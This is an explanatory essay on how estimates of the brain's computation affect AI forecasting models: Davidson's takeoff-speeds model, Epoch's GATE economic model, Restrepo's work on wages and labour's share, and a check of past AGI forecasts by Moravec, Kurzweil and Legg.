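| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 10³⁶ | 4 OOMs | 1 OOM | 7.5 years |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 10³⁹·⁶ | 5.5 OOMs | 1 OOM | 11 years |

Most of the variation comes from the gap. If the first row also had 1 OOM of room, takeoff would last a little over five years. It has more room because the threshold for 20% automation is about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which the report projects developers would reach around 2030. The other rows have 1 OOM because the model holds the room constant from 2030 until investors wake up. If automated research makes all three takeoffs 2.5 times faster, they last about 1.8, 3 and 4.5 years.

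### How many AI researchers the chips can run

Suppose developers have 10²² FLOP/s for running AI, about what ten million H100 chips provide. If an AI researcher needs as much computation as a brain, that is enough to run a billion researchers if the brain estimate is 10¹³ FLOP/s, ten million if it is 10¹⁵, or 100,000 if it is 10¹⁷. *Takeoff speeds report* assumes that about 20,000 people were doing high-quality AI software research when it was written. Even the smallest of these AI workforces would be five times as large as that human workforce.

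Research speed varies much less than these numbers do, partly because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work and wait for one another's results. Davidson's model assumes that ten people make more progress in ten years than 100 people make in one. If useful effort grew with the square root of the number of researchers, a 10,000-fold difference in that number would produce a 100-fold difference in effort.

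Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In the model, experiments limit software research much as laboratories and machinery limit chip research. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI with no extra equipment could speed up chip research about 100-fold. Suppose the same ceiling applies to software, and that *n* is the number of researchers relative to the 20,000. A simple formula with this ceiling, and with the strength of bottleneck that Davidson assumes between cognitive tasks, is:

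**research speed = (0.1 + 0.9 ÷ √n)⁻²**

| Brain figure | AI researchers on 10²² FLOP/s | n | Research speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | 1 billion | 50,000 | 92× |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 10 million | 500 | 51× |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 100,000 | 5 | 4× |

The 10,000-fold spread in numbers becomes a 23-fold spread in speed, nearly all of it between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷. Below 10¹⁵, developers already have more researchers than their experiments can keep busy. These figures are only an illustration, and the bottleneck could be weaker. A reviewer of Davidson's work points out in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* that researchers can often judge a new network design from runs several orders of magnitude smaller than the largest ones. If experiments limited progress less, the number of researchers would matter more.

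The calculation fixes the number of chips, which is appropriate for comparing brain figures in a given year. When developers first train AI that can do every task, the number of workers depends instead on the chips they used for training:

**workers = training requirement ÷ (length of training × FLOP/s per worker)**

Davidson assumes that each AI worker needs 10¹⁶ FLOP/s with 2020 algorithms. A training run of 10³⁶ FLOP that lasts 10⁷ seconds, about four months, uses enough computing power to run ten trillion of them. Raising the brain figure tenfold multiplies the training requirement by 63 and the computation per worker by ten, so the number of workers rises about sixfold. The number would be 250 billion with a brain figure of 10¹³ and 400 trillion with 10¹⁷. With a *higher* brain figure, developers therefore have more AI workers when they reach full automation, but fewer in any particular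 year. All of these workforces are large enough that, in the formula above, research runs within 1% of its maximum speed.

The brain figure could matter if training took very little compute. Davidson warns that if training required less than 10²⁸ FLOP, developers might not be able to run enough AI to speed up research significantly. The chips used for a four-month training run of 10²⁸ FLOP could run only 100,000 AI workers at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s each. But if the training requirement were low because the brain figure was low, each worker would also need less compute. At 10¹⁴ FLOP/s each, the same chips could run ten million workers.

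A large supply of computing power for running AI might also let developers use a smaller training run. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and picking the best improved performance as much as making the model 30 times larger. He thinks that letting AI work for longer on each task could reduce the training needed for full automation by 1 to 3 OOMs, which would bring his best-guess date forward by about five years. The reviewer's own analysis also gives a limit of about 3 OOMs. A higher brain figure leaves more running capacity relative to the requirement, so developers could use this method to offset part of the delay that the higher figure causes, but only up to that limit.

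### How far software can improve

Once AI does all the software research, better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who improve the software further. Whether this process speeds up or slows down depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. In Jones's model of ideas, *r* is the ratio λ ÷ β.

Suppose 1,000 AI researchers take a year to double the total amount of research done so far. If *r* is greater than 1, software efficiency more than doubles, and the same chips can run more than 2,000 researchers. The next doubling takes twice as much work, but there are more than twice as many researchers to do it, so it takes less than a year, and each later doubling is faster still. If *r* is less than 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before, and sustained progress depends on getting more chips.

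The brain figure doesn't affect this condition. Data on image recognition suggest that *r* is about 2.5, which *Takeoff speeds report* halves to 1.25 for the same reason that Cotra lowered her estimate of algorithmic progress. The report's simulations use values from 0.8 to 5, so the evidence doesn't settle whether *r* exceeds 1. Davidson puts the chance of a temporary acceleration from software alone at about 65%.

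The acceleration has to be temporary because algorithms can't become more efficient forever. The model limits how efficient software can get and makes progress harder near that limit. One benchmark for how efficient training could become is the 10²⁴ FLOP that Cotra calculates for a human lifetime before her adjustments. If full automation needs 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, a training method as efficient as human learning would reduce that requirement by 12 orders of magnitude.

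Much of the brain figure's effect cancels here as well, because the requirement and a lifetime's computation both rise with it. At 10¹³ FLOP/s, the requirement falls to 10³²·⁴ and a lifetime's computation to 10²², a difference of 10.4 OOMs. At 10¹⁷, the difference is 13.6. Revising the brain figure by four OOMs changes the scope for improvement by 3.2. Researchers use up some of that scope by improving algorithms before takeoff ends, and a higher brain figure gives them more years to do so.

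Human learning is a loose benchmark. A machine that starts without people's inborn abilities might never learn with as little computation as a person uses. It might also need less, since nothing shows that human learning is as efficient as learning can be. Either possibility could change the limit by more than a revised brain figure would.

If software progress keeps accelerating, AI could far surpass human level soon after reaching it. Davidson expects this to take less than a year unless people deliberately slow it down. *Takeoff speeds report* assumes that doubling software efficiency will by then take 4 million researcher-years, 100 times as many as when the report was written. Even if the requirement is only 10³² FLOP and developers assign only a tenth of the chips to the work, they could run 100 million AI researchers. Simple division gives about two weeks for the doubling, though the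 report estimates about a month. Long training runs and slow experiments could make it take considerably longer.

### Objections to the model

Some of the model's results seem counterintuitive. If a forecaster keeps the requirement for full automation at 10³⁶ FLOP and narrows the gap by raising the requirement for AI that can do 20% of tasks, takeoff becomes faster but full automation arrives later, because AI starts helping with research later. The reviewer wanted Davidson to point out such results wherever they might confuse readers.

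The effect depends on changing the gap while holding everything else fixed, and the model can't show that the gap would change alone. If takeoff is slow because companies struggle to fit AI into their work, for example, the same difficulty might limit how much AI helps with research. Slow takeoff and a late date would then go together.

Oddly, raising the model's compute requirement for the hardest tasks can also lower its requirement for easy ones. The model calculates the requirement for automating 5% of tasks by dividing the requirement for full automation by the gap raised to the power 9.5 ÷ 7. Suppose a forecaster decides that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more training compute than they had thought, but leaves the requirement for 20% at 10³². The requirement for full automation rises to 10³⁹ and the gap to 7 OOMs, so the requirement for 5% falls from about 10³⁰·⁶ to 10²⁹·⁵. Investors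 in the model then wake up about two and a half years earlier.

The formula has some justification, since tasks that vary widely in difficulty above the 20% mark may also vary widely below it. But a forecaster could reasonably believe that only the hardest tasks are further away. If the early requirements are set relative to the requirement for 20%, takeoff in this example lasts 11 years instead of 8.6. Raising the brain figure without changing the gap avoids this problem because it multiplies every requirement by the same factor.

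The reviewer has a more serious objection to the gap itself. Several of Davidson's arguments, including the one from brain size and IQ, give only a minimum for the gap, because they leave out how unevenly AI performs across different kinds of work. The gap must be at least as large as the highest of these minimums, but Davidson takes something closer to an average. The reviewer therefore suspects that the gap is larger than 4 OOMs and that takeoff would be slower, if progress works as the model assumes.

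The reviewer objects that a new way of prompting or combining AI models could produce a sudden improvement that Davidson's model can't represent, and human-level AI might then arrive much sooner. The reviewer also distrusts comparisons between brains and artificial networks, and wouldn't be surprised if a network could match the brain with 1% as many connections. In his own estimate, Davidson allows for sudden jumps by adding about ten percentage points to the chance that takeoff lasts less than a year. He otherwise lengthens takeoff by about 30% to allow for delays in gathering data and putting AI to use.

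The model also assumes that better software multiplies effective compute by the same factor in every training run. The reviewer cites contrary results from Droppo and Elibol, who compared LSTMs, an older kind of language network, with the transformers that replaced them. They found that the advantage of transformers grew with the size of the run. The compute an LSTM needed to match a transformer rose as the 1.18th power of the transformer's compute. A gap of 4 OOMs for LSTMs would then be only 3.4 OOMs (4 ÷ 1.18) for transformers. If later advances worked the same way, each would shorten takeoff and also reduce the brain figure's effect on the date, since an extra OOM in the old requirement would add only 0.85 OOMs to the new one.

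### How much of the uncertainty comes from the brain

Davidson ran his model 10,000 times with randomly chosen inputs. He then repeated the exercise with a lower range of training requirements:

| | Median requirement 10³⁶ | Median requirement 10³¹ |
|---|---|---|
| Median year of full automation | 2043 | 2034 |
| Takeoff, 10th percentile | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| Takeoff, median | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
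| Takeoff, 90th percentile | 12.5 years | 6.1 years |

The takeoff figures assume that full automation happens by 2100. Reducing the median requirement by five orders of magnitude brings the date forward by almost ten years but shortens the median takeoff by only 1.2 years.

Davidson also varied one input at a time between a conservative and an aggressive value. The training requirement had the largest effect on takeoff speed, followed by the gap, the penalty for doing research in parallel, and the returns to software research. The brain figure is part of the training requirement, which also depends on horizon length and on which of Cotra's anchors is right. Davidson doesn't report how much of the requirement's effect comes from the brain figure, so the ranking doesn't show whether that figure matters more or less than the gap or the returns to software research.

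In a rough estimate from the simulations, multiplying the brain figure by ten lengthens the median takeoff by about 20%. This assumes that takeoff changes by the same percentage for each OOM. At an elasticity of 1.8, five OOMs in the requirement correspond to 2.8 OOMs in the brain figure. The median would then be about 2 years with a brain figure of 10¹³, 2.9 years with 10¹⁵ and 4.3 years with 10¹⁷. These are close to the times in the earlier calculation after dividing by 2.5. By comparison, the 90th percentile of takeoff time in the main simulation is 16 times the 10th.

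The gap appears to affect takeoff speed more than the brain figure does. Davidson reports that lowering the gap from 4 OOMs to 3.3 shortens takeoff from about five years to four, or roughly 1.4 years per OOM. Near the central estimate, changing the brain figure by one OOM changes the length of takeoff by only about half a year. The gap is also more uncertain, with a plausible range of seven OOMs compared with four for Carlsmith's brain estimates. Uncertainty about the brain therefore probably widens the range of takeoff speeds less than uncertainty about the gap does.

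The published results don't establish the same claim about returns to research. *Takeoff speeds report* states that doubling *r* from 1.25 to 2.5 brings full automation forward by about three years and makes takeoff faster, but doesn't state how much faster. Lowering the brain figure tenfold brings the date forward by about three and a half years on the estimate above, so the two changes have about the same effect on the date. To compare their effects on takeoff, someone would have to rerun the model with the brain figure as a separate input. The reviewer recommends averaging the effect of each input over many values of the others.

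## What the brain figure does to growth and wage projections

AI that can do a task adds nothing to output until it runs on enough chips to do the task in quantity. Epoch AI's *GATE* therefore uses the brain figure to help estimate how much labour a stock of chips supplies. *GATE* does not model wages or prices, but the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo has modelled what people would earn once compute can do their work.

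### From compute to labour

*GATE* places every task in the economy on a scale from 0, the easiest for AI, to 1, the hardest. The size of the largest training run determines how far up the scale automation can reach. For a task at position *i*, one digital worker needs at least:

**10¹⁵ × 10⁹ⁱ FLOP per year**

The lower end comes from character recognition, one of the first tasks that computers took over. A small network can read a character with about a million FLOP. Reading twenty a second for a year takes about 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, which Epoch rounds up to 10¹⁵. For the hardest tasks, Epoch starts from Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or about 3 × 10²² FLOP a year, and raises it to 10²⁴ because it considers the brain highly efficient. It allows two orders of magnitude (OOMs) of uncertainty either way, from 10²² to 10²⁶. Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ is per second and the character-recognition figure is per year,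 so Carlsmith's is about 30 million times larger.

Developers can also make a model more capable by running it for longer. In GATE, this can make up for a training run about 300 times too small, but each digital worker then needs 100,000 times more computation. AI may therefore be able to do a task years before it is cheap enough to use.

To find the economy's total labour, GATE combines the workers on each task, human or digital:

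**effective labour = (∫ (workers on task *i*)^ρ di)^(1/ρ)**

The number ρ measures how well more of one task can make up for less of another. Epoch sets it at −0.65. Any negative value makes the tasks complements, so a shortage in one holds back the whole economy. If AI did half of all tasks in unlimited quantity, effective labour would rise only 5.8-fold if everyone moved to the other half, and 2.9-fold if nobody could change jobs.

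The table shows what happens when AI can do half of all tasks and people are free to move. It measures the digital workforce on each automated task against the number of people who used to do it, and holds buildings and machinery fixed:

| Digital workers per former human worker | Effective labour | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5× | 1.3× |
| 10 | 3.7× | 2.3× |
| 100 | 5.2× | 2.9× |
| 10,000 | 5.8× | 3.1× |
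| Unlimited | 5.8× | 3.1× |

If each digital worker needs 100 times as much compute, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many workers. An economy with 10,000 digital workers for each former human worker would be left with 100 and lose about 7% of its output. An economy that started with 100 would be left with one and lose more than half. The brain figure therefore matters a great deal while digital workers are scarce, but very little once the remaining human tasks are the bottleneck. When AI can do every task, that bottleneck disappears, and effective labour rises in proportion to the number of digital workers.

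### Two places for one number

The brain figure also affects GATE through the training requirement. Epoch puts the compute needed to automate every task at 10³⁶·⁵ effective FLOP, with a range from 10³³ to 10⁴¹, and takes both from Cotra's biological anchors. The training and run-time requirements are separate inputs, so raising the run-time figure 100-fold does not change the training requirement. With an elasticity of 1.8, a consistent revision would also raise the training requirement by 3.6 orders of magnitude, to about 10⁴⁰ effective FLOP.

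This would stretch out automation as well as delay it. GATE sets the compute gap between the start and completion of further automation at 55% of the distance, in orders of magnitude (OOMs), from the largest existing training run to the full requirement. The gap is about 5.9 OOMs by default and 7.9 under the revision. In Davidson's model, a forecaster has to adjust the gap by hand.

The base year may matter more than either effect. Cotra stated her requirements for 2020 algorithms, while GATE measures effective compute from 2025, and Epoch describes no conversion between the two. If algorithms improved threefold a year in between, the requirement should be 2.4 OOMs lower in 2025 terms, while a tenfold revision of the brain figure would change it by 1.8 OOMs.

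### What a digital worker costs

GATE starts from a hardware price of one dollar for 10¹⁸ FLOP a year. At that price, the chips for a worker who needs 10²⁴ FLOP a year cost $1 million, compared with the earlier $30,000 at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

To get a yearly cost, assume that chips last 3.3 years on average, which matches GATE's failure rate of 30% a year. Epoch based that rate on a supercomputer whose graphics chips lasted 2.8 years on average. Also assume that a 10¹⁵ FLOP/s chip draws one kilowatt, including cooling, and that electricity costs $0.10 per kilowatt-hour. Electricity then adds about $900 a year per chip.

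| Compute per worker | Price of chips | Cost per year | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's low figure | $300 | $100 | $0.01 |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, his central figure | $30,000 | $10,000 | $1.20 |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, his high figure | $3 million | $1 million | $120 |
| 10²² FLOP a year, GATE's low figure | $10,000 | $3,300 | $0.40 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP a year, GATE's central figure | $1 million | $330,000 | $37 |
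| 10²⁶ FLOP a year, GATE's high figure | $100 million | $33 million | $3,700 |

These costs leave out buildings, networking, staff and idle time. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's rental price of $2.50 an hour is about twice the figure in the second row.

The world's yearly earnings of $50 trillion come to roughly $14,000 for each of the 3.6 billion workers in GATE. A machine that needed only 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would already be cheaper than that, but one that needed 10²⁴ FLOP a year would cost about $330,000, or 24 times the average worker's earnings. Part of the difference comes from working hours. GATE multiplies the brain's FLOP/s by the number of seconds in a year, while a full-time employee works about 2,000 of the year's 8,760 hours. If a machine that runs continuously counts as 4.4 employees, the cost falls to about $75,000 for each person it replaces.

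Most work is also much cheaper to automate than the hardest tasks. Under GATE's formula, a digital worker halfway up the scale needs $30 of chips. If developers divide their chips among the tasks as efficiently as possible, replacing one average worker across the whole scale takes about $5,000 of chips. That figure falls to $90 if the hardest tasks need 10²² FLOP a year and rises to $290,000 if they need 10²⁶.

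Even the highest of these costs would probably not delay automation for long. In GATE, hardware initially improves by 27.5% a year and software by 70%, which together cut the cost of a digital worker by more than half annually. If that pace lasted ten years, a cost of $290,000 would fall to about $130. Training the AI that can do every task would probably take at least that long, so the brain figure affects GATE mostly through the training requirement.

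Epoch AI's experience with the model fits this conclusion. In its documentation, Epoch lists the most important inputs as the training requirement, the gap, and the returns to hardware and software research. The list does not include the run-time requirement, but Epoch had not yet published a formal sensitivity analysis when it wrote this.

### What people earn when compute can do their work

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that computers will eventually be able to do all valuable work with a finite amount of compute, and that the supply of compute will grow without limit. He calls a task a bottleneck if holding the amount of it fixed would either stop the economy from growing or make the task's price rise without limit. Energy production and logistics are likely examples. Other work, perhaps hospitality or the arts, is supplementary, because the economy can grow even if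 the amount of it stays fixed.

He proves that the economy eventually automates every bottleneck. If people alone did one of these tasks, their fixed numbers would hold back everything else, and it would pay to move some compute there. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, total output then becomes:

**output = A × (compute + compute needed to replace all workers)**

Here *A* is the output that one more unit of compute produces. A worker adds as much as the compute it would take to replace them, so competition sets the wage at:

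**wage = A × compute needed to replace the worker**

For someone who can do several tasks, the relevant task is the one that needs the most compute. People in supplementary jobs that haven't been automated earn less than that compute would cost, because otherwise it would pay to automate the jobs.

In the long run *A* is constant, so output grows at the same rate as compute. If AI also does scientific research, the growth rate becomes:

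**growth of output = growth of compute × (1 + 1/β)**

where β has the same role as in Jones's model of ideas. With β at 2 and compute growing 20% a year, output grows 30% a year. Neither growth rate depends on how much compute it takes to replace a person.

A revised brain figure changes the level of output. Suppose every task needs ten times more compute than expected. A unit of compute then does a tenth as much work, so *A* and the output that comes from compute both fall tenfold. If compute grows by 50% a year, the economy reaches any given level of output about six years later than it otherwise would. Output stays permanently below the path it would have followed, but it grows just as fast.

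It is tempting to conclude that wages must rise tenfold, since each person is now ten times harder to replace. But each unit of compute is also worth a tenth as much, and the two changes cancel exactly. The long-run wage moves only if the revision affects some tasks more than others. To see this, take an economy with two tasks whose output is the square root of the product of the amounts done, and let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be the compute needed to replace a worker in each. The economy divides its compute equally between the tasks, which gives *A* = 1 ÷ (2√(*a*₁*a*₂)). The wages are then:

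**wage in task 1 = ½√(a₁ ÷ a₂), wage in task 2 = ½√(a₂ ÷ a₁)**

Multiplying both requirements by 100 changes neither wage, but multiplying only *a*₂ by 100 raises the second wage tenfold and cuts the first to a tenth. A revised brain figure could well change the requirements unevenly. In GATE, for example, it changes the requirement for the hardest tasks but not the one for the easiest, which depends on character recognition. In Restrepo's model, such a revision would mainly redistribute income between workers.

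The dollar costs in the table behave differently because they use today's chip prices, which don't depend on the brain figure. While AI is a small part of the economy, a tenfold higher figure means that the wage at which an employer would switch to a machine is also ten times higher. In Restrepo's long run, however, the price of compute depends on what it can produce elsewhere, so a forecaster can't extrapolate falling chip prices and conclude that wages will sink to almost nothing.

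### When labour's share of income falls

Restrepo uses a brain figure only to illustrate how small labour's share of income could become. He puts the brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in one passage and 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ in another. His sources are Sandberg and Bostrom's study of brain emulation and Carlsmith's report, whose central figure lies below the first of these ranges. Labour's share can be no larger than:

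**compute needed to replace all workers ÷ (that amount + total compute)**

Replacing 3.6 billion workers would take 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s of compute if a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and 3.6 × 10²⁷ if it performs 10¹⁸. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ FLOP/s. If capacity grew by half an order of magnitude a year, it would pass the lower total in about seven years and the higher one in about thirteen. Once capacity reached the correct total, labour's share could be no more than half, provided AI could already do all the work. As capacity grew further, the share would keep shrinking towards zero whichever brain figure is right.

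The transition could be smooth or abrupt. If compute is scarce, employers automate gradually and total wages rise throughout, though an individual worker's wages may fall for a time. If compute is plentiful and software is the remaining obstacle, wages can drop suddenly when someone finds a way to automate the last task a group of workers can do. For a given date of discovery, a higher brain figure makes compute scarcer and a smooth transition more likely. But if a huge training run is what makes the discovery possible, the same chips could run so many digital workers that compute would hardly be scarce. Davidson's framework therefore points towards an abrupt transition.

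### Objections to Restrepo's model

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, question whether compute can replace everyone. People watch sport for human struggle and achievement, so no amount of computation would reproduce what an athlete sells. Restrepo anticipates this objection and argues that enough compute might make up for the missing human touch, as with an AI therapist who is always available, never tires and knows the patient perfectly. That may be true of therapy, where the patient wants to get better, but it is much less convincing for sport. The brain figure does not cap wages where customers are paying for a human being. The discussants accept that growth can continue anyway if AI does enough of the other work.

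They also doubt that doubling compute and labour would double output. Rare minerals could run short, and people tend to spend their money differently as they get richer. If some other input is scarce, output grows more slowly than compute.

The discussants consider the benefit to workers "much less assured" than Restrepo does. He proves that total wages after the transition are at least as high as they were before any automation. He imagines sending a small group of people to a zone without AI, where they would produce what they used to. In a competitive economy, their wages outside the zone can't be lower than the value of that output, or moving them would raise total output. The argument holds only if compute and labour are the only scarce resources, because otherwise people in the zone would have to compete with AI for land and energy. The comparison is also with an economy that has no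 automation at all, and Thompson and colleagues point out that workers today could still lose from further automation, especially if AI takes over their most expert tasks. If the owners of AI gained enough political power, wages might not match what workers contribute.

Restrepo assumes that the supply of compute will keep growing, and the most important objection for the brain figure is that it might not. The discussants note that the quality-adjusted price of ordinary processors fell by 48% a year from 1994 to 2004 but by only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013. AI chips have recently improved much faster than that, by 49% a year according to Epoch, but they face the same physical limits. If progress slows, automation could remain possible but too expensive, and the supply of compute might stop growing.

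If computing capacity stopped growing, the brain figure would permanently affect how income is divided. With capacity levelling off at 10²⁷ FLOP/s, labour's maximum share in the formula above would be 0.4% for a brain figure of 10¹⁵ and 78% for 10¹⁸. In Restrepo's own model, both figures would eventually lead to the same labour share, because compute keeps growing until any difference in the compute needed to replace a person no longer matters.

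### Explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, examine whether AI could make the economy grow about ten times faster than it does now. Economists often call growth above 30% a year explosive. They start from the fact that an economy can't quickly turn its output into more people, but can use it to build more chips to run AI workers. If doubling labour and capital doubles output with existing technology, and the extra labour also improves the technology, output more than doubles and can fund a still larger expansion. Even without that improvement, the AI workforce might grow fast enough to push growth above 30%.

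They weigh this against counterarguments, including regulation, physical bottlenecks in production, and the possibility of slow automation. They find explosive growth plausible if AI can replace most human labour, but don't think the evidence justifies high confidence.

Epoch's simulations suggest that growth could accelerate well before AI can do everything. Potlogea and Ho's *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025) reports that growth in GATE can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated 30% of tasks, and 30% a year when it has automated between 50% and 70%. By contrast, they cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 2% to American GDP over ten years.

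Much of this acceleration is a one-off rise in output that arrives quickly. GATE starts with 10% of tasks automated. With plenty of digital workers and no new buildings or machinery, going from 10% to 30% raises output by about 50%. If this takes two years, the economy grows by 23% a year. Raising the brain figure 100-fold widens GATE's gap by about a third. If compute grows at the same pace, the same automation then takes about 2.7 years and growth falls to 17% a year, but the eventual gain in output is unchanged.

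After full automation, the brain figure can affect the growth rate more directly. Suppose the economy spends fixed shares of its output on chips for digital workers and on other capital, and both wear out at the same rate. Using GATE's weight of 0.65 on labour, growth before depreciation is:

**growth rate = constant × (cost of a digital worker)^(−0.65)**

A tenfold higher cost cuts growth by a factor of about 4.5, for example from 90% a year to 20%. This doesn't happen in Restrepo's model, because he fixes the growth of compute in advance. A revised brain figure therefore changes only the level of output if compute grows at a given rate, but it also changes the growth rate if the economy has to pay for its own compute.

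While technology is improving, the effect is mostly a delay. At GATE's initial rates of progress, the cost of a digital worker falls tenfold in about three years, after which the slower economy could grow as fast as the other one did. Eventually GATE's computers reach a limit of 2 × 10³⁸ operations a year, set by the heat they give off. The brain figure then determines how many workers that much compute can run, and so once again affects the level of output. Epoch warns that GATE is likely to make poor predictions near and after full automation, so this last stage is best read as showing how the equations behave.

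There are also reasons to distrust the earlier stages. By default, GATE projects that the world economy will grow 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. It also calculates that the best investment in AI for 2025 would have been $25 trillion. They suggest that the world may be investing too little, but accept that the model may have left out something investors can see. They then changed three assumptions together, so that developers captured less of the value of their research, investors were unsure how much work AI could ever automate, and displaced workers could not change jobs. Growth was still 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated, and it became explosive around full automation. This makes the acceleration more credible, but the changes don't account for the shortage of robots or legal limits on AI.

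### Physical work, regulation and energy

The first published results from *GATE* were based on the assumption that AI could replace human labour in every task without additional equipment such as robots. Physical work makes the brain figure less important. If machines can't do some of it, the limited number of human workers holds back the rest of the economy, as in the earlier table. When machines need robots to do the work, much of the cost of a digital worker is unrelated to computation. For example, if a robot costs $50,000 and carries $320 of chips, the price of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s after a 100-fold improvement in hardware, raising the brain figure tenfold adds less than 6% to the cost of the machine.

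Restrepo handles physical work by treating energy and computation as a single resource, which he assumes will keep growing. This simplifies the proofs but hides the possibility that factories and robots grow much more slowly than computing power. In that case, factories and robots would limit output growth, and needing less computation to match a brain would mainly leave more chips idle.

Regulation can have the same effect. Epoch gives lawyers and judges as examples of workers whom the law might protect from automation. If the law reserved 20% of tasks for people, unlimited AI in GATE could multiply effective labour by no more than about 59, and output by no more than about 14 with other capital fixed. The brain figure affects how soon the economy approaches these limits but not the limits themselves. Under a rule that limited the size of training runs, however, a higher brain figure could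 rule out full automation permanently.

People can keep jobs that AI is able and legally allowed to do if automating them costs too much. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of tasks that computer vision could already automate. The study found that employing people would remain worthwhile for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

The effect of an energy shortage depends on where it occurs. If mines, factories and transport can't get enough energy, cheaper digital workers do little to help. But if the shortage limits how many chips can run, the brain figure matters more. At one kilowatt per 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a billion brain equivalents of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each would draw one terawatt, about 6% of the world's present energy use. If each needed 10²⁴ FLOP a year, GATE's figure for the hardest tasks, they would draw 32 terawatts, about twice what the world uses now.

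## Checking the forecast against events, and when to drop the brain figure

Forecasters have used estimates of the brain's computation to predict when human-level AI will arrive since the 1970s, so some of their predictions can now be checked against events. Each very large training run that doesn't produce human-level AI also suggests that it requires more computation. More recently, some forecasters have stopped basing the requirement on the brain and started from what existing AI systems can do.

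### The published dates

The AI Futures Project thinks the method has a surprisingly good record. It considers the early predictions of Moravec, Kurzweil and Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, better than what their contemporaries would probably have said. By its account, Moravec predicted in a 1988 book that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Kurzweil and Legg had each settled on the late 2020s by about 2000.

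Moravec's own texts suggest that he changed his mind much less than this, moving his date for human-level AI by about a decade. The 2010 date comes from a passage about hardware in his 1988 book, *Mind Children*. He projected that a $10 million supercomputer would match the brain's computing power, which he then put at 10¹³ operations per second, before 2010, and that a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. The book's published description predicts machines with human equivalence "within forty years", or by about 2028. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he expected robots to begin reasoning like people between 2030 and 2040. His 1999 article *Rise of the Robots* gives 2040 for a freely moving machine with human intellect, although the line under the title gives 2050.

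Kurzweil has kept to 2029, a date that the publisher of his *The Singularity is Nearer* traces to his books of 1999 and 2005. What he expects by then is less clear. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* quotes his prediction that computers will pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s. In that test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes the claim that AI will be able to "do everything that any human being can do" by 2029, which is much stronger because a program could pass the Turing test without being able to rewire a house.

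Legg's record is the most precise. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) wrote that for ten years he had predicted roughly human-level AI in 2025. He then worked out a probability distribution, with 2025 as the most likely year, an average of 2028, and a 90% chance of a date between 2018 and 2036. Two years later he gave a 50% chance by 2028 and a 90% chance by 2050, which hardly moved the centre of his forecast but gave late dates much more weight.

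His target has also become more specific. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, the 2028 date now refers to an AI agent that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do. He expects AI that covers the full range of human thought, including new scientific theories, three to six years later. If he meant the full range in 2009, his forecast has moved into the 2030s.

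Most of these dates are still in the future, but several smaller forecasts can already be checked. Two are Kurzweil's forecasts of hardware prices. In *Long Live AI* (Forbes, 2005), he put the brain at 10¹⁶ calculations per second and expected $1,000 to buy that much by around 2020. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his book of the same year, gives 2023.

| Forecast | Due | What happened |
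|---|---|---|
| Moravec: 10¹³ operations per second for $10 million | Before 2010 | A university did it for about $6 million in 2004 |
| Moravec: person-sized robots that do simple chores | 2010 | None were on sale |
| Legg: one system that learns basic vision, hearing, movement and language | End of 2019 | DeepMind's Gato covered most of the list in 2022 |
| Legg: a supercomputer with 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 2020 | The fastest reached about 4 × 10¹⁷ |
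| Kurzweil: 10¹⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 | 2020 or 2023 | $1,000 buys about 3 × 10¹³ at the price of an H100 |

The hardware forecasts were mostly good, apart from Kurzweil's. Chips fall short of his forecast by a factor of 300, and at Epoch's improvement rate of 49% a year, they would need about 14 more years to close the gap. Moravec later expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁴ operations per second by about 2030, and at H100 prices it already buys a third of that. Kurzweil and Moravec used the same method and reached different results largely because their brain figures differed by a factor of 100.

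The forecasts about what machines would do were less accurate. Moravec expected his chore robots to have the brainpower of a lizard, about 5 billion instructions per second, and ordinary desktop computers passed that speed years before 2010. He said in 1999 that he would be proved wrong if robots had enough computing power for a whole brain and still couldn't match some animal or human skill. The chore robots' delay is weaker evidence against him, since the software might only need more time. But it shows that software can be years behind the hardware, even when the goal is only a robot with a lizard's brainpower.

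### Whether the record is good evidence

The AI Futures Project's verdict depends partly on its own forecast. Legg's prediction of 2028 and Kurzweil's of 2029 look good today because many forecasters now expect human-level AI around 2030, but they will look like failures if it arrives in 2060. The project also compares the three men with their contemporaries only informally, relying on what those contemporaries "probably would have said" rather than on their recorded forecasts.

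The three are not independent successes either. EDRM's *Shane Legg's Vision* (2023) reports that Kurzweil's 1999 book influenced Legg's first estimate. When a reader of Legg's 2009 post pointed out that other people with similar expertise disagreed with him, Legg replied that the few he had asked gave similar estimates, but conceded that his sample was quite likely biased.

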